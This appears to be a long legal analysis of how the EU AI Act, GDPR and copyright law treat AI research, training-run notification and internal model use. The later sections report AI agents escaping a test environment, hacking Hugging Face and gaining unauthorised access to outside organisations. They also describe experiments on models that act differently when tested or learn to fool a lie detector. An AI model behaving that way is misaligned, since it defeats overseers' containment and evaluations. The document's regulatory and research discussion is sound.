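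A broad definition of research weakens the GDPR less than it would weaken the AI Act, because researchers must still follow the GDPR and only some of their duties become lighter. A company that collected personal data for another reason may find it easier to reuse the data for research, may keep the data longer, and may sometimes refuse a request to delete them. In exchange, it must protect the people concerned, for example by replacing names with codes. Under the AI Act's scientific-use exclusion, none of the law applies. A court could therefore reasonably accept a loose definition of research under the GDPR but reject it under the AI Act.

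Recital 159 would also fit badly with recital 25 of the AI Act, because technological development and demonstration sounds a lot like product-oriented research.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has tried to pin the concept down. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it opened for consultation in April, list six signs of genuine research:

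- a methodical approach, usually with a hypothesis or a research plan;
- respect for the ethical standards of the field;
- results that others can check and that the researchers share;
- qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and publish their answers;
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, though a commercial aim may sit beside it;
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

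Work that has all six features is presumed to be research. If some are missing, the company has to justify its claim that the work is research. In the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial counts as research, but a retailer's study of its customers' purchases for marketing does not.

The most relevant example is an imaginary start-up, GSPM AI, that studies bias in generative models. Its study qualifies as research, but many facts count in its favour. A foundation pays for the work and requires open results, a university supplies qualified researchers and an ethics board, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. A company that ran the same study alone would have more to prove.

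The model-organism study would do well on method and publication, but independence is harder to establish. The researchers would need to be free to publish unwelcome findings, and they are not if the product team can stop a paper. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle, since the EDPB accepts that they may limit what a company shares.

Guidance on what counts as scientific research is somewhat circular. The EDPB cites recital 25 of the AI Act among its sources, while lawyers interpreting the AI Act look to the GDPR.

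The EU may soon add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. The Commission proposed one in November 2025, in the data part of its Digital Omnibus, but only the AI part has become law so far. Under the proposed text, quoted in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the field's ethical standards. It could include technological development and demonstration, and could also serve a commercial interest.

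Wyber, who writes from the point of view of libraries and universities, thinks the definition could become a reference point for other EU laws. That is plausible, and the AI Act is an obvious candidate. Wyber also writes that no EU law yet defines research in its operative provisions, but REACH does.

The data protection authorities want a tighter definition of scientific research. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, welcomed the idea of a definition but asked lawmakers to require independence, a systematic method and verifiable results. They also wanted to move the phrases about innovation and commercial interest into a recital, because neither helps to distinguish scientific research from other kinds. They pointed out that product development may support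 innovation without being scientific research. This is close to the distinction in recital 25 of the AI Act.

The definition is still under negotiation. The digital-rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft appeared to drop it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A month later, the *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* from Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomed the progress in that position and proposed further changes to the definition. The Council therefore seems to have restored some version of the definition.

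The European Parliament is more divided. Wyber reports that the two members in charge, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, largely kept the Commission's definition in a joint draft of June 2026, then proposed opposing definitions. Salla, from the centre right, follows the OECD's model for research and development. Kaljurand, a social democrat, would drop the sentence on commercial interest and limit research to independent work in the public interest. Several other amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can count as research, while some members on the far left and far right want to exclude this work. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027.

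This matters less to AI companies than one might conclude from the argument in Parliament. Cornelißen explains that the Council also wants the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI with personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. A company that can rely on legitimate interest has less need to call its training runs research.

A GDPR definition of scientific research would also not help the company meet the hardest part of the AI Act's exclusion, the requirement of a sole scientific purpose. The Commission's text allows research to have a commercial aim as well as a scientific one, so the definition might help the company show that its model-organism study is scientific, but not that science is its only purpose.

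### Copyright: the kind of organisation

Training data usually include copyrighted text and pictures, and copying them requires permission or a legal exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, writes that lawyers now largely accept that text and data mining covers training AI models, though perhaps not every copy made in the process.

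Article 4 of the directive lets anyone mine material they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. For material on the public internet, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as museums, and owners cannot opt out of it.

A research organisation can be a university, a hospital or any other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must also work on a non-profit basis, put all its profits back into research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation, for instance as a shareholder, must not get preferential access to the results. The organisation may partner with companies and use their technology for text and data mining.

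A commercial laboratory like Google DeepMind does not fit this definition, however good its science, and neither does the company in the test case. That company may train its model organism on web pages under Article 4, but it must respect opt-outs that a university doing the same experiment could ignore.

The Hamburg courts have had to decide how closely a non-profit can be involved with commercial interests before it loses this privilege. LAION, a German non-profit association for AI research, built a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion images paired with text, which companies then used to train their own models. One of the images was by the photographer Robert Kneschke. LAION had downloaded it from the website of a picture agency that prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Kneschke asked the court to stop LAION from copying the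 picture.

The Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. Quintais explains that the judges treated building the dataset as scientific research, even though it is only a preparatory step for later work. The non-commercial nature of LAION's research was decisive. The judges held that the research remained non-commercial even though companies trained models on the dataset and some LAION members had paid jobs with such companies. They also suggested that LAION would probably have lost under Article 4 because of the opt-out.

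The Higher Regional Court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells, it accepted LAION as a non-commercial association whose purpose is AI research. This implies that the court did not think the companies' later use made the research commercial.

The appeal judges disagreed with the lower court about Article 4. According to the law firm Freshfields, they found LAION's copying lawful under that exception too, because the opt-out was not machine-readable. This part of the ruling may matter more to companies, which can use Article 4 themselves. It is not final. *Laion AI image scraping row escalates* (Preiss, 2025) reports that Kneschke has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

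The dispute covers only the copying LAION did to make its dataset. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) pointed out that it was not about training a model. A company that copies the same pictures to train a model needs its own permission or exception, and cannot rely on LAION's status as a researcher.

The same approach would make sense under the AI Act. If a charity trains a model purely for science and a company later builds a product on the findings, the charity's purpose has not changed, and the company takes on a provider's duties for its own product. AlphaFold 3 is different because Alphabet's drug company could use the model while its rivals could not. That resembles the preferential access the copyright directive rules out.

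Quintais argues that when a research organisation mines data within Article 3, the work is also largely free of the AI Act's obligations, at least until someone markets a resulting model. This is probably right in most cases, but the reason is the purpose of the work, not who does it. Lawmakers already had a definition of a research organisation when they wrote the AI Act, but they did not use it in either exclusion. For example, a tutoring chatbot that a university gives its students is not research, even though the university is a research organisation.

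### Which tests would suit AI?

| | REACH, scientific research | GDPR | Copyright, Article 3 | AI Act, Article 2(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Anyone | Anyone; the EDPB looks for qualified, independent researchers | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Why | Experiments, analysis or chemical research, including quality control | To add to society's knowledge; a commercial aim may accompany this | Scientific research | Scientific research alone |
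| How much | Under one tonne a year | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No limit |
| Containment | Controlled conditions | Safeguards for personal data | Secure storage of copies | None |
| Who benefits | No test | Society; the EDPB looks for shared results | No preferential access for a controlling company | No test |
| The company's model-organism study | Passes if contained | Probably passes if the researchers are independent | Fails | Doubtful, because of the commercial plan |

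The Act's exclusion for science rests almost entirely on purpose, the hardest of these criteria to check from outside. The EDPB's six signs could help, since a research plan, an ethics review and a record of publishing unwelcome results are all evidence of what a laboratory was trying to do. The Commission could use the signs in its promised guidelines without changing the law, provided it treated them as evidence and not as conditions for the exclusion.

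A test based on the kind of organisation is easier to apply but suits copyright better than safety. It makes sense to let a non-profit copy pictures that a company would have to pay for, but a model that can do harm is no safer when a charity has trained it. The rule on preferential access has a similar limit. A regulator could check it by looking at contracts and shareholdings, and it would expose some commercial projects presented as science, but it would not make a leak or an accident less likely.

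Containment is the test most closely tied to the harm the AI Act is meant to prevent, but Article 2(6) does not include it, so a court could not easily read it into the text. Lawmakers could add it, and chemical laboratories have worked under a similar rule for almost two decades.

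## Duties that begin while a large model is being trained

Unlike EU chemicals law, the AI Act generally does not require companies to notify the authorities of product research. The exception is for developers of the largest general-purpose models, who may have to notify the Commission before training ends and manage a model's risks while they build it. These duties are hard to reconcile with the development exclusion, which leaves development work outside the Act until release.

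Suppose a company plans to train a large language model and sell access to it worldwide, including in the EU. The model will have 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company will train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a 90-day main training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was about the same size.

### Counting the computation

The threshold for presumed systemic risk is 10^25 operations. For most language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an estimate of six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six compute the model's prediction, and four compute how to correct it. The company's total is 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25. Training passes the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, which is 28% of the run, or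 day 25 if the pace is steady.

The company can also calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. About 9,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed for 90 days, give the same total. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, but that doesn't change the result for this company, because 30% less would still be 2.5 × 10^25.

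Computation outside the main run also counts if it makes the model more capable. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training text, even text the company discards. If another model of the same size wrote a trillion tokens and the company kept a tenth of them, the computation for the whole trillion would count, adding about 2% to the total. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and exploratory research that only helps the staff learn how to train better.

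The Commission also leaves out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. This is harder to defend, since the smaller model inherits the parent's abilities. A company could train a very large model, keep it in-house and release a distilled version that stays under the threshold.

### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page shows no changes made by the 2026 amendments.

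The second trigger will usually come first, because companies reserve chips and settle the size of a run well in advance. The Commission's guidelines tell companies to estimate total training compute before the main run starts and to notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If a company settles its plan 20 days before training, its notice is due six days before the run begins. If it could wait until it passed the threshold on day 25 of the run, the notice would be due on day 39, with 43% of the run over. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, in case a longer run or later fine-tuning takes the model past 10^25.

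The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The company can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for example by submitting benchmark forecasts. It might have a decent case in late 2026, because the legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. The Commission will not count planned safeguards as a reason to drop the classification, and the company's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If a company fails to send the notice, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company.

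These guidelines date from July 2025, and the Commission doesn't seem to have revised them since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, but both are probably mistakes. The contents it describes match the 2025 text, and the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gives 18 July 2025.

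### When the lifecycle begins

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (Article 55). Recitals 114 and 115 extend the work on risk and security to the model's entire "lifecycle", which the Act does not define.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the company does to the model afterwards, before and after release, but not the small test runs that engineers use beforehand to choose a design. So for the largest models, the Commission treats unregulated research as ending on the first day of the pre-training run, whereas under Article 2(8) it ends at release.

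The guidelines are slightly inconsistent about the starting day. They require risk assessment throughout the lifecycle, which means from day 1, but they also require a provider to comply from the moment the model meets the threshold, which would be day 25. The difference matters little to a company that has already notified. For security, day 1 is more sensible, because the company has to protect its computers before they hold anything worth stealing.

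Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework for managing systemic risk and commits to continuous assessment during development. This includes lighter evaluations at points the company chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training computation. The company in the example could test the half-trained model's hacking skills every 25 days and decide beforehand what result would make it stop.

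The Framework also has to say who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's eighth commitment, lists four roles that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the commitment applies during training, someone must be responsible for the model's risks before there is a product.

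### Can the duties apply before release?

The EU AI Act says it does not cover development, yet a Commission question-and-answer paper connects notification, training records and risk reduction to the development stage (LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025)). Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the EU's general-purpose AI rules, says many of the most important ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026)).

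The argument that no duties apply before release rests mostly on the Act's wording. Article 2(8) excludes development work from the whole Act, with no exception for large models. Under Article 3(63), a model still in development is not yet a general-purpose AI model, and Article 52 applies only to general-purpose models. Article 52 also puts the duty on the "provider", which by definition must have placed a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, accordingly says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this view, the company has no duties on day 25 or day 90.

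The opposing argument is that Article 52 would then make little sense. By release, the main training run is over and the company knows whether the model passed the threshold, so the words "will be met" would matter only if the company went on training a released model. Recital 112, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that providers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. It adds that the notice helps the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market", which a notice sent after release cannot do. The recital explains words already in Article 52 and adds no duty. The EU's courts also prefer interpretations that give a provision some practical effect.

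A duty that started at release would also come too late to prevent some harms, because somebody can steal a model before then, and a model with access to tools can do damage during a test.

The Commission has taken the second view on notification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the guidelines expressly allow for notice before training is complete. It adds that the AI Office had promised to explain how providers' duties apply during development, but that the final text contains no significant explanation. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* does not resolve the conflict that the Act applies to a model's provider only if the model reaches the market, yet requires the provider to notify before it does.

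In its guidelines, the Commission asks for notice from providers that are training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. This wording suggests a compromise in which the duty would depend on the company's plans, so a laboratory that trained a huge model purely as an experiment would not have to give notice. But this compromise still treats a company as a provider before it meets the definition of one.

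A conditional reading fits the text better. Under this reading, the company becomes a provider when it releases the model in the EU, and the Commission can then ask whether it notified in time and managed the risks during training. If it did not, it has broken the Act, but there is no breach if it never releases the model. This reading gives Article 52 a real function without changing the definitions. Its weakness is that nobody can enforce the duties during training, when an early warning would be most useful.

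| Point in the project | The Commission's approach | If duties start only at release |
|---|---|---|
| Small test runs | No duties | No duties |
| Six days before the main run | Last day to notify | No duties |
| Day 1 | The lifecycle starts, and with it risk management and security | No duties |
| Day 25 | The model passes 10^25 operations | No duties |
| After day 90 | Risk management continues during fine-tuning | No duties |
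| EU release | Documentation, training summary and copyright policy are due | All duties start, including notification |

### A company that never plans an EU release

Now suppose that the company trains the same model but plans to sell it only in the United States. If no duty can apply before market entry, it owes the EU nothing. The opposing argument, taken literally, would oblige every laboratory in the world to notify Brussels of a run this large, because Article 52 does not mention where the model will go. That cannot be right. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market. A laboratory in Paris that sold only to Americans would not have to notify either. (Nor would a run of this size reach California's threshold, which is ten times higher.)

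A developer's private intention to keep its model out of the EU may not be enough to avoid these duties. If another firm builds the model into an app and sells the app in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat the original developer as the model's provider, unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU. If it had, the app maker is the provider and has to document a training run it did not carry out.

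The company might also change its mind and decide on a European launch six months after training. Counting literally from day 25 would then make its notice months late, although until that decision it had no plan that could have triggered the duty. Starting the two weeks at the decision would be fairer, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provide for this.

So the duty to notify depends on plans that outsiders cannot see, much as the scientific-use exclusion depends on purpose. A company that wanted to delay notifying could say it had not yet decided where to launch. The AI Office would have good reason to doubt this if the company already sold its earlier models in Europe. It would have less evidence if the company were a new laboratory or kept its best model for its own staff, though some internal use may count as placing a model on the market.

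### What release demands about the past

Once the company releases the model in the EU, it must describe work that the development exclusion covered. Article 53 requires technical documentation of how the company trained and tested the model, including where it got the data, how it selected them, and how much computation and energy it used. The AI Office can ask for this documentation. The company must also give businesses that build on the model a version suited to their needs and publish a summary of the training content.

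Article 2(8) does not exempt the company from these duties, because they arise at release even though they concern earlier events. Developers of open-source models are often exempt from the technical documentation requirement, but not for models with systemic risk, so this company could not avoid the requirement by making its model open source.

The duty to have a copyright policy is more awkward, because the policy must provide for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, and the Commission wants companies to apply it throughout the model's lifecycle. If a company ignored opt-outs during training, writing a policy on release day will not undo the copying, and the only full remedy may be to retrain the model. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission's guidelines do not require retraining where it is impossible or disproportionately burdensome,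 as long as the company discloses and justifies the gap. They make no such allowance for newer models. But the Commission defines the lifecycle as starting with the main training run, and companies usually collect web data before then.

These retrospective duties probably matter more to most companies during development than the disputed ones do. The engineers should keep a log whether or not Article 55 applies on day 25.

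### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance (European Commission's *Article 91*). It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it wants to investigate systemic risks. This can include access to source code (European Commission's *Article 92*). The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that refusing an information request is punishable on its own (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026)).

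Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". It does not say that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the region, although the article cited above says it does. If an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model in law, the AI Office has no clear right to inspect it, and withdrawal and recall have no effect on a model that nobody has put on the market.

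The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

Two incidents that summer made the dispute over development a practical one. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that they had already handed over documents voluntarily,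 but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape, which is close to the "controlled conditions" of chemicals law.

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. The argument is stronger for a model that never leaves the laboratory than for one already on sale, because the development exclusion ends at release and the Commission treats later work as part of the same lifecycle. The two companies would also find it hard to refuse the AI Office's questions. Both are providers because they already sell other models in the EU, and the AI Office may ask how they contain and test their models to check whether those products comply. A company with nothing on the EU market could refuse more easily.

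The AI Office also has to know about a training run before it can ask about it. Its whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions, may be its best source on a company that has not notified it. But the Office has limited capacity. Christoph describes its unit for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

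## Models used inside the company before or without release

AI companies use their best models internally before customers can use them. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for about six months before its release in March 2023. Pistillo lists GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as later examples. Anthropic gave its staff provisional versions of Opus 4.6 late in training, and more employees started using them over time. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 finding by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, that the companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

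Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, were already doing significant engineering work at these companies. When results were easy to check, the agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth.

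The development exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. If internal use counts as either event, the exclusion for a model like GPT-4 ends months before release, and a company can't keep a model outside the Act indefinitely by never selling it. The dispute matters most for models with no planned European release. If a company plans to release a very large model in the EU, the Commission already expects it to manage the model's risks from the start of training.

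Pistillo makes the fullest case that internal use counts under the EU AI Act. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an earlier version of the argument in December 2025. Its summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), and Pistillo's later text both describe the matter as an open question.

### From own use to market placement

Pistillo starts with AI systems. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making the system available. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between employees and customers as users, and if a company builds a tool for its staff, their use of it is the intended purpose. So a Californian company that gives engineers in its Dublin office access to an internal coding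 agent has put a system into service in the EU.

This part of the argument is convincing, because the words "own use" would otherwise have no effect. If a bank in Frankfurt writes software to rank its own job applicants and never sells it, the applicants need the same protection as they would if the bank had bought the software. It would be strange if the bank could avoid the high-risk rules by writing the software itself.

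The company would owe few duties for the coding agent as a system, though, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main duties for a powerful general-purpose model are in the chapter on models, and under Article 2(1)(a) they start only when the company places the *model* on the market.

Pistillo fills this gap with recital 97, under which a general-purpose model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal use nearly always involves building the model into a system, since a model needs an interface, tools and permissions before it can read a company's code or run experiments. On Pistillo's reading, the engineers in Dublin therefore trigger the duties for the model as well as those for the agent. Weights that only sit on a server would stay outside the Act, but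 they are of little use in that form.

The development exclusion therefore ends at first internal use. If the Act had applied to GPT-4 and OpenAI staff in the EU had been using it internally, the duties could have begun about six months before the public release.

Pistillo suggests, without relying on recital 97, that in-house use of a model might itself be market placement. Market placement requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's 2023 regulation on goods linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples.

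Pistillo has doubts about this route because it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The comparison with deforestation law also seems weak, because a furniture maker that imports timber for its own workshop brings goods into the EU from someone else, while a developer that keeps its own model has not received it from anyone or passed it on.

A company whose European staff use an internal system is probably also a "deployer" in the EU, which would bring it under the Act through Article 2(1)(b). This adds little here, because the chapter on general-purpose models puts its duties on providers.

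### The case against

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1)(a) lists both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for AI systems, but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Pistillo wonders whether lawmakers saw no need to include "putting into service" for models, since a model in use is normally part of a system. That is possible, but speculative.

The definition in Article 3(63) makes the objection stronger because it has an exception for models still in research or development. When an AI laboratory uses an unreleased model to write code for training the next one, it is using that model for development in the plain sense of the word. So the definition seems to exempt the use that worries Pistillo most.

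Pistillo argues that building the model into a working system already places it on the market, which ends the exception. This argument depends entirely on recital 97, although Pistillo does not let recital 109 override the Act's articles. In defence of relying on recital 97, Pistillo cites a 1989 ruling in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital may cast light on the meaning of a rule. But recital 97 also has an obvious purpose that does not conflict with the articles, which is to cover a company that sells a chatbot but never sells the model underneath. Applying it to an engineer's internal tool is harder, because the Act defines market placement as supply on the Union market, and the engineer in Dublin is not obviously on any market.

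Another sentence of recital 97 exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This would cover an assistant that summarises meetings or searches old experiments, but not a model that helps decide whom to promote. Pistillo quotes the sentence only in a footnote, although it is one of the better arguments on the other side.

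It is harder to say whether a model used for AI research counts as essential. A coding agent was arguably not essential if engineers could have built the next product without it, only more slowly. That is difficult to argue if the agent wrote most of the product's code. The drafters may have been thinking of models that keep an existing service running rather than models that help build a future one.

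However, the exemption also supports Pistillo's argument, because an exemption for purely internal processes would be unnecessary if internal use never triggered the duties. The next sentence supports the argument more strongly, stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. Companies therefore can't easily rely on the exemption for the largest models, which this debate is about.

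Pistillo also argues that if internal systems built on narrow models fall under the Act and internal general-purpose models don't, the law covers the weaker technology and leaves out the more capable one. Pistillo concedes that this may be consistent with the rest of the Act, since the commentators Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems. The contrast is also limited because companies have substantial duties for narrow internal systems only if the use is high-risk. Still, it is odd that the Frankfurt bank would have to comply from the first day it used its program, while a laboratory could use its most powerful model for a year with no duties.

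On balance, Pistillo is right about systems and has a decent but uncertain case about models. On models, the articles support the companies' position, but Recital 97, taken as a whole, supports Pistillo's. The case is strongest where staff use a very large unreleased model for all kinds of work. The recital limits the research exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a model that also drafts contracts and fixes bugs in products already on sale doesn't meet that condition. The case is weakest where a company lets only its researchers use the model.

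### Use outside the EU

Even if Pistillo is right about models, a company may be able to avoid the Act by controlling who has access to them. The definition covers own use "in the Union", and Pistillo accepts that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret those words. The simplest interpretation is that somebody in the EU has to use the system. A company based in San Francisco could then keep its unreleased models outside the Act by withholding them from its European offices until launch, though this would make work somewhat harder for the engineers there.

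Article 2(1)(c) closes part of this gap, because it covers foreign systems when people in the EU use their output. In Pistillo's example, a company runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe, who use them in their work. But the clause applies to systems and does not mention models, so it adds little in a case like the coding agent, where the Act imposes few obligations on the system.

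If an internal system in California designs a new model and the company sells that model in Germany, a court would probably not treat the model as the system's "output used in the EU". That reading would bring nearly every large AI company's research system under the Act, along with the design software of any foreign factory that exports a car to Europe. In either case, the new model would be subject to its own requirements when it went on sale.

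| Situation | On Pistillo's reading | If models need supply to others |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in Frankfurt ranks job applicants with its own software | High-risk system in service, with full duties | The same |
| Engineers in Dublin use a coding agent built on an unreleased general-purpose model | The model counts as placed on the market and its duties apply | The agent has few duties and the model none until release |
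| Only staff outside the EU use that agent | Probably no duties, unless people in the EU use the output | No duties for the model |
| The weights sit on a server and no system uses them | No duties | No duties |
| Researchers plant a flaw in a small model purely to study it | Outside the Act as science | Outside the Act as science |

### When a test becomes use

Pistillo's reading depends on when a model was first used, and companies rarely have a clear date for that. Staff try early versions of a model both to get work done and to find its faults. The development exclusion covers testing, so a company has a reason to describe the whole period as a test. GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI included a good deal of safety work, and some of that time would have fallen under the exclusion under any reading.

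Research on a model can overlap with its use inside the company, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. During this limited use, the model failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access.

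OpenAI learned about the model's faults because people were using it. A lawyer for the company could fairly argue that this use was testing. A regulator could reply that only the earlier evaluations counted as testing.

A sensible dividing line would be whether staff rely on the results. If an engineer gives the model work that needed doing anyway and keeps the output, the company is using the system for its intended purpose, whereas setting an artificial task and discarding the answer is a test. The exclusion would then end early in most companies' trials. One drawback is that a company that tries a model on its own staff before selling it would come under the rules sooner than one that goes straight to market. But the alternative is to let each company decide when its research has ended.

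### Is building a successor scientific research?

A company that loses the development exclusion could still rely on the scientific-use exclusion. The most important internal use to test against that exclusion is AI research itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists as one risk that AI systems are automating AI research and development. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Pistillo summarises the worry as a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next until people can no longer understand, check or control the result.

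Pistillo sorts AI research by the criteria of scale and purpose from EU chemicals law. Experiments on deliberately flawed models count as science, and they go beyond hidden triggers for bad behaviour:

- researchers train a model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, and see whether it starts to misbehave in unrelated ways;
- they build a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, then try to suppress that reaction by adjusting its internal activity;
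- they give a model a secret objective and ask other researchers to find it.

Interpretability models also count as research, while using graphics chips more efficiently and fixing weaknesses in current systems count as product work.

Whether the research exclusion covers a model can depend on whether the model is the subject of the research or a tool for it. A small model with a planted flaw, made for the experiment, is a subject. A company's newest general-purpose model, trained for many purposes, is a tool when the company uses it to design that experiment, write the code and analyse the results. Recital 25 keeps such tools under the Act even if the experiment is pure science, so the exclusion can cover the flawed model but not the model that helped to make it.

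Some of the safety examples are also closer to product work than Pistillo's classification suggests. One study that Pistillo counts as scientific added a lie detector to the training process to see whether the model would become more honest or merely learn to fool the detector. If it had simply become more honest, the obvious next step would have been to train commercial models that way. The study would then closely resemble a training procedure that repairs a weakness, which Pistillo calls product-oriented. The difference is whether the researchers wanted to know the answer or already planned to use it, which an outsider can't easily see.

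Pistillo does not resolve the hardest case, a general discovery that later ends up in a product. For example, an AI system might invent and test a new way for networks to learn, and its developer might then adopt the method for its next generation of models. The discovery would be science when the system made it, but would become commercially valuable soon afterwards.

A company should not lose the research exclusion just because it later uses the research in a product. Almost any good finding about AI is useful to someone who builds it, so if eventual use were the only test, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. A fairer test would be what the company had arranged beforehand. If researchers publish a finding and the product team picks it up a year later, the research had a scientific purpose. But a company that runs a system every night and automatically passes the system's best ideas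 to the team training the next model had a commercial purpose from the start.

By that test, using a model to build its successor is not scientific research in the Act's sense, since the successor is the planned result and the company means to sell it. A model that a company trained for general use also fails the exclusion whatever the laboratory does with it, because it was not "specifically developed" for science. Regulators should prefer this second reason, because they can check how a company trained a model more easily than why its staff used it.

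A company could avoid the second reason by training a model only for AI research and never selling it. The exclusion would then apply only if research aimed at the company's own future products counts as scientific, and recital 25 suggests that it doesn't. Pistillo raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" in the Act doesn't include research on AI at all. That seems wrong, since recital 25 refers to scientific research and development "on AI systems or models".

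### AlphaEvolve and the lattice papers

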